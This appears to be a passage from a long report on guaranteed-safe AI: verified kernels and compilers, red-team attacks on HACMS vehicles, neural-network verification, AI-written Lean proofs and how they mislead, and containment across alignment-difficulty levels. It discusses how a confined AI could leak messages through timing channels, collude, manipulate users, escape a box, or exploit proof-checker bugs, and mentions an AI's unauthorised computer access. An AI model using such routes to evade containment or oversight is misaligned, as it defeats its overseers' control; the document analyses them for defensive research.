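seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program on a computer can access. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its developers have proved that the code does what its specification describes and nothing else. Few programs have proofs this strong, but those that do have withstood testing and attacks remarkably well.

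### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

The main seL4 proof, completed in 2009, shows that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows. This rules out whole classes of programming error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which attackers often exploit to take over a computer. seL4's website also lists security proofs for some versions of the kernel. In those versions, a program can't read or change another program's data, or interfere with its access to resources, without permission. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, the protection against unauthorised changes holds no matter what the other program does. The kernel's developers therefore avoided relying on trust in other people's software, just as guaranteed-safe AI tries to avoid relying on trust in an AI.

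Verifying the seL4 kernel took much more labour than writing it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving the proof tools. Each line of C needed about 48 lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, estimates that even the first version of the proof, at 200,000 lines, would have made a stack of paper half a metre high.

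Fisher and colleagues give similar figures for other verified programs:

| Program | Purpose | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Operating-system kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CertiKOS | Running several operating systems on one computer | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt | Confining untrusted code in a web browser | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 |
| SHA-256/HMAC | Authenticating messages | 407 | 14,400 | Not given |
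| CompCert | Translating C into machine code | 42,000 with proof | Included | 3 |

Proving a ten-million-line program correct at seL4's rate would take 11,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to length. Engineers can check much larger programs if they accept weaker guarantees. Facebook's tool Infer processes millions of lines of code, but it shows only that two common kinds of error are absent.

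The seL4 team reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in unverified versions of seL4. The developers made this comparison themselves, but it is fairly convincing because the same group maintained both kinds of code, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result.

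CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code, has been tested more independently. John Regehr built a tool that generates random programs to expose errors in compilers, and by 2011 it had found 325 bugs in various compilers. The few in CompCert were in a part that its author had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's team used about six years of processor time to look for cases where the verified part produced wrong code, and found none.

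CompCert took much less work than seL4, partly because it has a short specification, which is that the machine code must behave as the original program does. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can define a correct microkernel so briefly. A compiler also works in separate stages, so CompCert's author could prove each stage correct on its own, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other.

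### Attacks on real vehicles

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether verified software could protect whole vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). DARPA first gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the original vehicles, with full access to their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in all of them. It took over a small quadcopter in flight and could have crashed Boeing's self-flying helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, or sent it anywhere.

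The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to *HACMS*, DARPA's account of the programme. They proved that the new software would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks and failed to break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and ran the camera software in a separate compartment, under an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux. They gave the red team full control of that compartment. The team could destroy the camera software but couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter stayed safe.

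The six weeks without a successful attack were only a test, and a better team might have succeeded. The proofs give reason to expect that other attackers would also fail, but the proofs covered only part of the vehicles. Much of the new code was written in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does the right thing. The argument that the verified parts made the whole helicopter secure was also partly informal.

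In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers added something close to a gatekeeper: a verified "geofence" that overrides the other software if the Little Bird helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. Neither malware installed by a disloyal mechanic nor a camera supplied with malware could make the helicopter fly outside that area. The geofence needs only the helicopter's position, the boundary and the ability to take control, not information about who is attacking or why.

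This explains much of the programme's success. Engineers could write each requirement in a few lines, such as "only authenticated commands reach the flight computer", and everyone could agree on what counted as a failure. The untrusted software could affect the rest of the vehicle only through a few known connections. The seL4 team says its method works when the way the parts connect is enough to guarantee the property, perhaps with a few small trusted components. The method helps less if the property depends on the behaviour of a large component, as it would if the helicopter had to recognise which buildings were hospitals.

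DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks. In 2025, Collins Aerospace reported that its team had completed an initial integration of seL4 into aircraft mission software.

### Verification in a commercial cloud

Formal verification is also used in mass-market cloud computing. Cloud companies run programs for many customers on the same physical computer, and software called a hypervisor keeps each customer's programs separate. In 2026 Amazon made a formally verified component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, a permanent part of its cloud computers that use Graviton5 processors. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, up from about 260,000 when Mulligan (2025) announced the project in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025.

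Amazon's existing hypervisor was too complicated to verify, because it managed devices and decided which customers' programs to run as well as keeping customers apart. The engineers moved the job of keeping customers apart into a small new component, and let the old hypervisor access customers' data only with that component's permission. They wrote the component in a restricted version of Rust, leaving out features that would have made proofs harder.

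To show that data stays private, the engineers proved a property called noninterference. Suppose one customer's secret is either 0 or 1, and everything another customer can observe is the same in both cases. After the computer's next step, the second customer's observations must still be the same in both cases, except for information the rules allow the first customer to release. If this holds at every step, the second customer can't learn the secret from anything the model represents.

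According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proof so far covers the main operations for managing virtual machines and part of the handling of certain errors, but not yet the management of some attached devices. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof also assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs, so they could check whether the specification captures what customers mean by isolation.

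### Controllers that contain neural networks

Physical controllers are harder to verify than a kernel because their proofs also need a model of the machine and its surroundings. They are harder still if they contain neural networks, because nobody wrote the rules those networks follow. But a network still follows a precise sequence of instructions, so engineers can in principle verify it like any other program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains.

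Collision avoidance has been one of the main test cases. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, uses small neural networks that receive a few measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed. Because these are physical quantities, engineers can state useful requirements. For instance, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must never advise that there is no conflict. Proving that the aircraft will miss each other also requires a model of how both will move and how quickly they will respond to the advice.

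For most other networks, researchers prove a property called local robustness. It means that small changes to one particular input x₀ don't change the network's answer:

answer(x) = answer(x₀) for every x within a distance ε of x₀.

If x₀ is a photograph of a stop sign that the network classifies correctly, the proof covers every image that differs from it by at most ε. No test could check so many images, but they all look almost the same. The proof does not cover a photograph of the same sign taken from across the road.

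The usual way to prove robustness is to calculate bounds on the output of each layer in turn. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how these bounds can be too loose. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The output is always 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But the simplest method bounds the two results separately, which gives −2 to 2 for each and therefore −4 to 4 for their sum. If the safety limit is 3, this method can't prove that the output stays below it, even though it always does. The error can grow quickly as a network gets deeper.

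More careful methods track how the results depend on each other. If that isn't enough, the verifier can split the problem into cases. A common type of artificial neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron whose input could be positive or negative gives two cases. With 100 such neurons there can be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

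Robustness proofs have nevertheless reached fairly large networks. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) applied verification to a network with 105.8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which plans how to move and store 821 pieces of transport equipment for Airbus's Beluga cargo aircraft. They tested whether changes of up to 5% in the details of a problem, such as flight delays, could change the network's decisions. They proved robustness on four of ten sample problems and found counterexamples on the other six, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per problem.

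This is a small sample, and another result suggests caution about the software. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, the share of images that one network provably classified correctly rose from 18% to 78% as the researchers allowed larger changes to the images. It should have stayed the same or fallen, because the larger range of changes includes all the smaller ones. Deshmukh and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Even if the Airbus result is right, it shows that four plans were stable but doesn't show whether they were good.

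Vorobyov and Ilyushin handled an even larger network, with more than a billion parameters in a single hidden layer. They used it to measure how much computer memory the calculations needed, not to establish that a useful system was safe. They also obtained a complete proof of a property of a network that classifies small photographs into 100 categories. Researchers compare their tools on problems like these at an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

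The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 9,000 times as many as the Airbus network. Faster computers could help verification reach larger networks without doing much to help it prove the properties that safety requires. Proof that a language model's answer stays the same when someone changes the question very slightly would not be enough reason to trust it with a power station.

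Engineers can check a neural network's commands as it runs instead of verifying the network itself, as in a case study where neural networks flew F-16s with verified backup plans. They can also rely on learned certificates, which Ammann favours in a 2026 thesis for systems such as power grids, where finding a conventional proof may be impractical.

### ARIA's application projects

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was meant to provide the missing demonstrations by using AI with quantitative safety guarantees in real physical systems, in areas such as energy, clinical trials and supply chains. ARIA's programme page gives the most detail about SAILS, a project on the supply of medicines. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of what they do, and identified the most promising uses for the approach. It is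 now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems.

This is useful evidence that experts can describe part of an industry formally. It doesn't yet show that an AI can run a supply chain within a proven limit on risk, and ARIA's account gives no such limit. A convincing result would need to include the proven limit, the assumptions behind it, and how much performance the operator gave up to achieve it.

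ARIA let its first round of physical applications run to completion, but cancelled the planned second round when it shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It gave the rapid progress of AI as the reason, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the projects had failed. But it means the programme's original claim about physical systems will get a much weaker test than ARIA had planned.

### What the proofs leave out

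Every proof about a real system leaves something unproved. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where an error could still make the kernel fail. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct on one type of processor, and they don't cover another 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

The hardware also has to work as modelled. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, which no proof about the software can prevent. In the grid's gatekeeper, one flipped bit could turn a rejection into an approval. Engineers can reduce this risk by running copies of the checker on separate chips and comparing the results, but the guarantee then depends on how often the chips fail together.

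Other assumptions concern the hardware. Some devices can write directly to memory without going through the main processor, so a device that misbehaves can overwrite the kernel. Engineers have to verify the software that controls these devices or block their access to memory. HACMS also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not physically reach the vehicles. It proved that the quadcopter would act on every valid command it received, but an attacker could still stop commands from arriving by jamming the radio.

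Information can also escape through channels that the model doesn't include. Programs on the same computer share parts of the processor, so one program can sometimes work out what another is doing by timing its own operations. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues explain in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* that ordinary operating systems and hardware can't stop these attacks, and seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover them. This matters for a confined AI, which could send a message to a cooperating program on the same computer by slowing some operations down. Lau and colleagues show that special hardware can help, but engineers would have to include timing in the model and prove that the isolation holds.

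### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Verifying the system around an AI is already feasible. The proof that the seL4 kernel stops programs from changing each other's data without permission doesn't depend on what those programs do, so the same proof would hold if one of them were a powerful AI with a trillion parameters. The grid operator could put the AI in one compartment and the proof checker in another, and connect only the checker to the power stations. The kernel would then prevent the AI from bypassing the checker, as long as the assumptions behind the kernel's proof held.

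A proof of this kind limits where the AI's output can go, but not what it contains. On the Little Bird, an attacker who controlled the camera could still send false data to the mission-planning software, which therefore had to check the data before using it. The grid's checker can do this for generator settings, because engineers can state which ones are acceptable. An AI agent that shops online is harder to control, because a verified system could limit it to three websites and £100 a day but couldn't determine whether the user would have wanted what it bought.

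The problem is worst when the AI's job is to talk to people. Its messages must leave the compartment to be useful, and a verified kernel will deliver a manipulative message as reliably as a helpful one. To rule out manipulative messages, engineers would need to define manipulation formally and prove that the model never produces it. Robustness proofs cannot replace this, because a perfectly robust model could still give the same bad advice every time.

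## What AI theorem proving changes and what it leaves undone

People spent years proving seL4 correct, but AI can now write many proofs. In 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and a computer checked every step. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise of guaranteed-safe AI, that AI can find the proofs in time, but much weaker evidence about specifications and world models.

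### How an AI works with a proof checker

An AI prover starts from a statement in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. It writes a proof, or part of one, and runs Lean on it. Lean accepts the proof if every step is valid. Otherwise it returns an error showing where the proof fails, and the AI tries again. For example, the AI might be trying to prove that the power line's certificate V doesn't rise in expectation at 90°C, where V is 0.1. If it takes V at 80°C to be 0.1 instead of 0.01, the expected value comes to about 0.18. That is more than 0.1, so Lean rejects the step and the AI has to look for its mistake.

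Developers can also train the AI by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts a proof, so nobody has to grade its attempts by hand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argued that this reward is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

Long proofs also need planning. In 2026 Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a map of which theorems depended on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents finished in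 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Nobody needs to trust the agents, because every proof must pass Lean's kernel, the small program that checks it. About 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof came from the early, failed efforts, but these lines are harmless.

The proof files themselves can be dangerous, because Lean files can contain code that runs while the computer processes them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes opening the Fermat proof only inside a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete everything on the machine. A grid's gatekeeper should therefore accept proofs only as inert data.

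### From competition problems to open conjectures

In 2024, the best evidence Ammann could offer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was that scores on miniF2F, a benchmark made up largely of competition problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in one year. In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's proofs and verifying them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits failing to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself in less than five years.

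In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the argument in 88 hours, and that a second model took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. In November Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is a conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers.

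A few days later Anthropic published a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. Both add up many products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign and the permanent doesn't. Computing the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. No fixed power is enough for the permanent, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

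AI still can't prove every true statement on request. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but its system had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Proving a grid safe should be more routine than proving a famous conjecture, but no known method is sure to find a proof quickly whenever a reasonably short one exists. Such a method would exist if P equalled NP. The grid operator therefore still needs the existing controls for when the AI finds no proof.

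### Programs that AI writes and verifies

A verified program consists of code, a specification and a proof that the code meets the specification (*AlgoVeri*, 2026). Benchmarks differ in how many of these the AI has to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and *P³* (2026), which takes its tasks from real software libraries, both supply the specification and leave the AI to write the code and the proof. An AI could get a perfect score on either without showing that it can work out what a program ought to do.

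*CLEVER* (2025) directly tests whether an AI can write a correct specification. The AI reads a description in ordinary language, writes its own specification and has to prove it equivalent to a hidden correct one. Its program must then satisfy the hidden specification instead of its own, so it can't make the task easier by writing a weak one. This is a good test, but it requires a correct specification to compare against, and nobody has one for the safety of a national grid.

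*VERINA* (2025) scores the three parts separately. More than 40% of the AI-written specifications passed tests for being neither too loose nor too strict, but AI provers could prove this formally for fewer than 4%. Much of that gap probably came from weak provers. Provers have improved a great deal since, but better provers can't fix the specifications that were wrong.

Another problem is that most programmers don't write in Lean. If a language model translates a program into Lean, it may change what the program does, and the proof will then be about a different program. *AutoSpec* (2026) avoids this by using a mechanical translator for programs in Rust, a language common in security-critical software.

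The most impressive AI-verified program so far is con-leche, a proof checker for Lean. Under heavy supervision from the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote it and proved that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, as long as set theory is consistent. Lean's creator reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Breitner then used AI to produce a Rust translation and a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, so one compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

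Lean included con-leche in a release less than three months after Breitner first described a forerunner of it to Claude. A separate project to verify a Lean checker had already been running for years. Con-leche is directly useful for guaranteed-safe AI because every gatekeeper needs a reliable checker. Its requirement was also unusually clear, and logicians had already studied it in depth.

### Precise statements

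How much faster proofs help depends on how much of the work was proof in the first place. If proofs take up a share s of the effort on a project and AI makes them free, the effort falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If AI eliminated the human effort of writing proofs, the total effort for seL4, where the proof took 11 of 13 person-years, would fall by a factor of 6.5. For a grid project that spent 30% of its effort on proofs and the rest on modelling, specification and review, the factor would be only about 1.4.

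Mathematicians rarely have this problem, because their questions usually come with a precise statement. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully before anyone had a proof. Grid engineers would have to write their own formal statement, including a model of the whole grid.

Even in mathematics, a statement can depend on many definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most important definitions,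 and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

When mathematicians already believe a theorem, a proof of its formal version is reasonable evidence that the definitions are right, because a mistake in them would often make the formal statement false and so impossible to prove. A mistake in a safety specification can instead make the proof easier. If engineers forget to require spare capacity on the grid, there is less to prove, so an unexpectedly easy proof could be a warning that a requirement is missing.

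### How a checked proof can mislead

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny presents seven tiny files that Lean reports as built successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is a prime number. Three of the files pass every automatic check by changing what familiar symbols or words mean, which only a person who reads the definitions will notice.

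Mismatches also occur without trickery. About 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper settles a conjecture from 1960 in full, while its code proves a narrower corollary. Lean is still a safeguard. Three papers in the release were retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

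The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker result than its paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's notes on its own proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says".

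Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. That doesn't refute the theorem, because Lean checks only its own version of the argument. The mismatch wouldn't matter to a grid operator either, since only the checked version would control the grid. Their general result matters more for safety. They argue that removing the ambiguities from mathematical prose, so that a translation keeps its meaning, is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that reliably for every text. People and AIs can still translate particular statements correctly, but somebody has to check each translation. Engineers' safety requirements are also usually vaguer than mathematicians' theorems.

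A gatekeeper can at least prevent anyone from swapping in a different statement by storing the specification that people approved and rejecting a proof of anything else, however similar. The operator then only has to worry about whether the approved specification was right.

An added axiom is another way to make a false statement provable. This is easy to detect in mathematics because Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Grid engineers can't forbid all other axioms, because a proof about the grid has to assume facts about the physical world, such as how quickly a line can heat up. Lean can list those assumptions too, but an engineer has to judge whether they are true.

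The checker may also have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited an error in Lean's kernel. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Lean's developers released a fix within days.

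Experts drew different lessons from this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), replies that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. This is only partly reassuring for an operator facing a hostile AI, because although two bugs are harder to find than one, an AI that is good at finding bugs can look for both.

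Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a text-handling error in Lean that made it display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. Ilunga's team found the error with the help of GPT-5.6. AI has made such bugs easier to find, for attackers and for the people who fix them. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), con-leche's creator reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

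The checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof are an example of careful practice. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted an inert copy of the proof. This took about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of the checkers, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, while the grid AI makes a proposal every five minutes. Routine certificates would be far shorter than this proof, but an operator would still have to limit their size.

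### Whether the help comes too late

Andrew Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but argues that many of the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling and specification. If only a superintelligent AI can solve them, the safeguard will arrive too late to prevent the danger.

Ammann replies that AI can help people with this work without doing all of it. An assistant could suggest parts of a model, propose corrections and look for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake, much as coding assistants already do for programmers. It could also search the scientific literature for theories that the model should include. Ammann intends the approach for AI that might manipulate its users or help someone cause a catastrophe, but can't yet discover and exploit new physics by calculation alone. AI therefore has to be able to give this help before it becomes too capable to contain, a point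 that may come well after it first becomes dangerous.

Events since 2024 have supported Ammann's view on proofs. By November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear without its help, and ARIA cancelled its plan to fund work on them. The proofs of 2026 supported his prediction. A general-purpose model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic's researchers later formalised another major theorem in three days using three ordinary paid subscriptions, so a grid operator may not need a leading AI company's resources to use such tools.

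The evidence on models and specifications is weaker. Axiom's classification project showed that AI can now produce formal definitions faster than people review them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven experts in formalisation, is optimistic about AI but warns that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage. A model of a grid that nobody had time to read could do more damage.

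AI systems have also gained dangerous abilities in the meantime, as Claude's unauthorised access to real computers and the newly found weaknesses in cryptography showed. The systems that can help build safeguards are therefore the same kind of systems that need them. Ammann had hoped to use narrow AI for modelling, so that a scheming assistant couldn't plant errors, but the leading results in formal proof have come from general-purpose models. An operator who asks one of these models to draft a specification is relying on it to get the specification right, which no proof-checking kernel can verify.

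The timing objection is weakest for software with short, clear requirements. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other critical infrastructure. He expected faster results from software because developers can test and correct it much more quickly than physical systems. The objection is still strong for biology and other fields where experts would have to build and review a large new model, since better provers do little to speed up that review.

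## At which levels of difficulty the combination is coherent

Sammy Martin's ten-level scale ranks ways to align an AI. Guaranteed-safe designs try to use an AI safely without aligning it, so they have no single place on the scale. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the approach a "high security containment solution" from which people can still get useful information.

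Guaranteed-safe AI designs rest on the claims that people can't trust an advanced AI's behaviour and that they can specify and enforce safety anyway. The first claim becomes more plausible as alignment gets harder. But an AI that is very hard to align may also be very hard to contain, which would make the second claim false. Both claims can therefore be true at only some levels of difficulty.

### The range of AI that the designs are meant for

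Ammann sets a lower and an upper limit on the AI's capability. An AI passes the lower limit when it could greatly increase a malicious person's ability to cause large-scale harm. Even talking to such an AI may be unsafe, because it might exploit its users' psychology, copy itself to other computers like malware, or do research that improves its own abilities. Ammann expects today's tests and safety training to be inadequate for these systems. The upper limit is an AI that can discover new physical principles by calculation alone and exploit them. It could do things the world model rules out, so a proof based on that model would offer little protection.

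The upper limit should probably cover mathematics as well. The newly found weaknesses in cryptography involved no new physics, but an AI that kept such a weakness secret could use it to break an assumption in the grid's world model. An AI may reach the limit in one field long before it does in others.

Dalrymple's original aim was more ambitious. He assumed that human feedback and reverse-engineering would fall short, and he also doubted debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. Writing as davidad, he thought that two debaters would become almost certain to collude as they approached superintelligence, but that a large, carefully designed group of AIs could be made very unlikely to collude. If human feedback, scalable oversight and interpretability all fail, alignment is at level 7 or above. His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) therefore proposed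 keeping a superintelligence in a box and taking from it only plans that solved limited tasks and provably met safety criteria.

Three levels of capability determine whether either version can work. Let D be the level at which an AI becomes too dangerous to use directly, U the level at which it can do enough to reduce the overall danger from AI, and F the level at which containment fails. A suitable AI has to be at or above both D and U but below F, so the designs need

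max(D, U) < F.

Otherwise, every AI that a gatekeeper can contain is either safe to use without one or too weak to make much difference. Capability isn't really a single number, and F will vary with the task. An AI might fail to get harmful settings past the grid's gatekeeper but still get a harmful DNA sequence past a screening program, because people understand power lines better than they understand cells.

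### From level 1 to level 10

The placements in the table are inferences from Martin's definitions and the limits above. Neither Martin nor Ammann has proposed them.

| Level | Place for guaranteed-safe designs | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not needed for alignment, because training on feedback is enough | An aligned AI can still make a catastrophic mistake that a proof would have prevented |
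| 4–6 | One option among several | Better oversight and interpretability also work for tasks that nobody can specify |
| 7 | The best fit, because people can't trust the AI but can still contain it | Containing an AI is much easier if nobody acts on its output |
| 8 | In conflict with the level's premise that containment fails, unless developers cap the AI's capability | A sudden gain in capability could carry the AI past the cap |
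| 9 | Only versions that replace neural networks with verified code | A neural network would probably have to write the code |
| 10 | Only restricted uses of weaker AI | Restricted uses don't stop someone else from building a superintelligence |

At levels 4 to 6, the choice depends on the task. Scalable oversight might make an AI's medical advice trustworthy, whereas a gatekeeper can't check advice without a specification of harm. Either approach could work for the grid, but an operator who doesn't know whether the level is 6 or 7 has a reason to prefer the gatekeeper. At level 7, AIs alter their internal processes to evade interpretability tools, so those tools could give the same clean result at both levels. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes alignment as harder to verify at higher levels. Checking a proof about generator settings takes the same work at every level, although gaps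 in the specification matter more when the AI is looking for them.

Level 7 fits best because its definition in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* includes both conditions the designs need. At this level, AIs routinely defeat oversight, but researchers can still contain them well enough to run dangerous experiments. A gatekeeper could get useful work out of such AIs while researchers look for a way to align them.

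However, Martin's experimenters need a weaker kind of containment than the grid operator, because they can keep an AI on an isolated computer and never act on anything it produces. The operator has to release settings every five minutes, and each one gives the AI a chance to exploit an error in the specification or the world model. A reader of Ammann's article who generally favours formal verification asked how much economically valuable work consists of tasks where people can prove that a solution is correct and unique. At level 7, the answer largely determines how much of the AI's value a strict gatekeeper can preserve.

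Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the need for guarantees on AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that a general method for producing narrow applications could be widely useful, even if each application is limited. That seems plausible for infrastructure and software, but it doesn't help with open-ended conversation.

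At level 8, Martin assumes that an AI that has gone through a sharp left turn is superintelligent and that nobody can contain it or experiment on it safely. A gatekeeper is useless against such an AI. Developers could try to keep their systems below that point, as Ammann's upper limit requires, but the turn is sudden by definition, so they would have to stop training before a threshold without knowing where it is.

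Dalrymple's list in effect contradicts Martin's assumption that containment must fail. This is a reasonable challenge, because level 8 rules out learning from experiments but not proving things about a container before putting anything dangerous in it. Dalrymple wanted developers to verify the whole computing environment before training a dangerous model, and cited DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that they could. They would also limit the complexity of the plans that left the container, so that no plan could hide a message large enough to contain another superintelligence. Strict controls would keep people from helping the AI escape, and the system would erase its data if intruders got into the data centre.

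One reader asked how this would stop an AI from driving people mad with persuasive arguments. Dalrymple replied that the system would accept only one kind of argument from the superintelligence, a proof that a proposed controller met the specification. People would settle questions of value beforehand, with the help of AI assistants no smarter than themselves. This closes the most obvious route for persuasion, but the proof of containment is only as reliable as its model of the computer. Ordinary security proofs leave out some timing channels, and a superintelligence might find a channel that no engineer has thought of.

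Dalrymple also tried to remove the AI's reasons for seeking power. An AI that maximises its chance of success can always gain from a little more control, so he proposed capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, beyond which extra control would not raise the score. The cap works as an incentive only if the AI pursues the score it is given, which nobody can assume at level 7 or above. It is more useful as part of the standard for accepting plans, together with his proposed penalty for plans that make the world diverge too far from what would have happened without the AI.

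Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal fits level 9 best, because it would mostly run verified conventional code instead of neural networks. But a neural network would still have to discover the methods that code uses, and developers would have to contain the network while it did. Since level 9 lies beyond the sharp left turn, they could contain only a network too weak to have gone through one.

The same is true at level 10. Weaker AIs could still run power grids behind gatekeepers, and people might value these uses more if they could never safely build anything stronger.

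### Whether dividing up the work avoids the alignment problem

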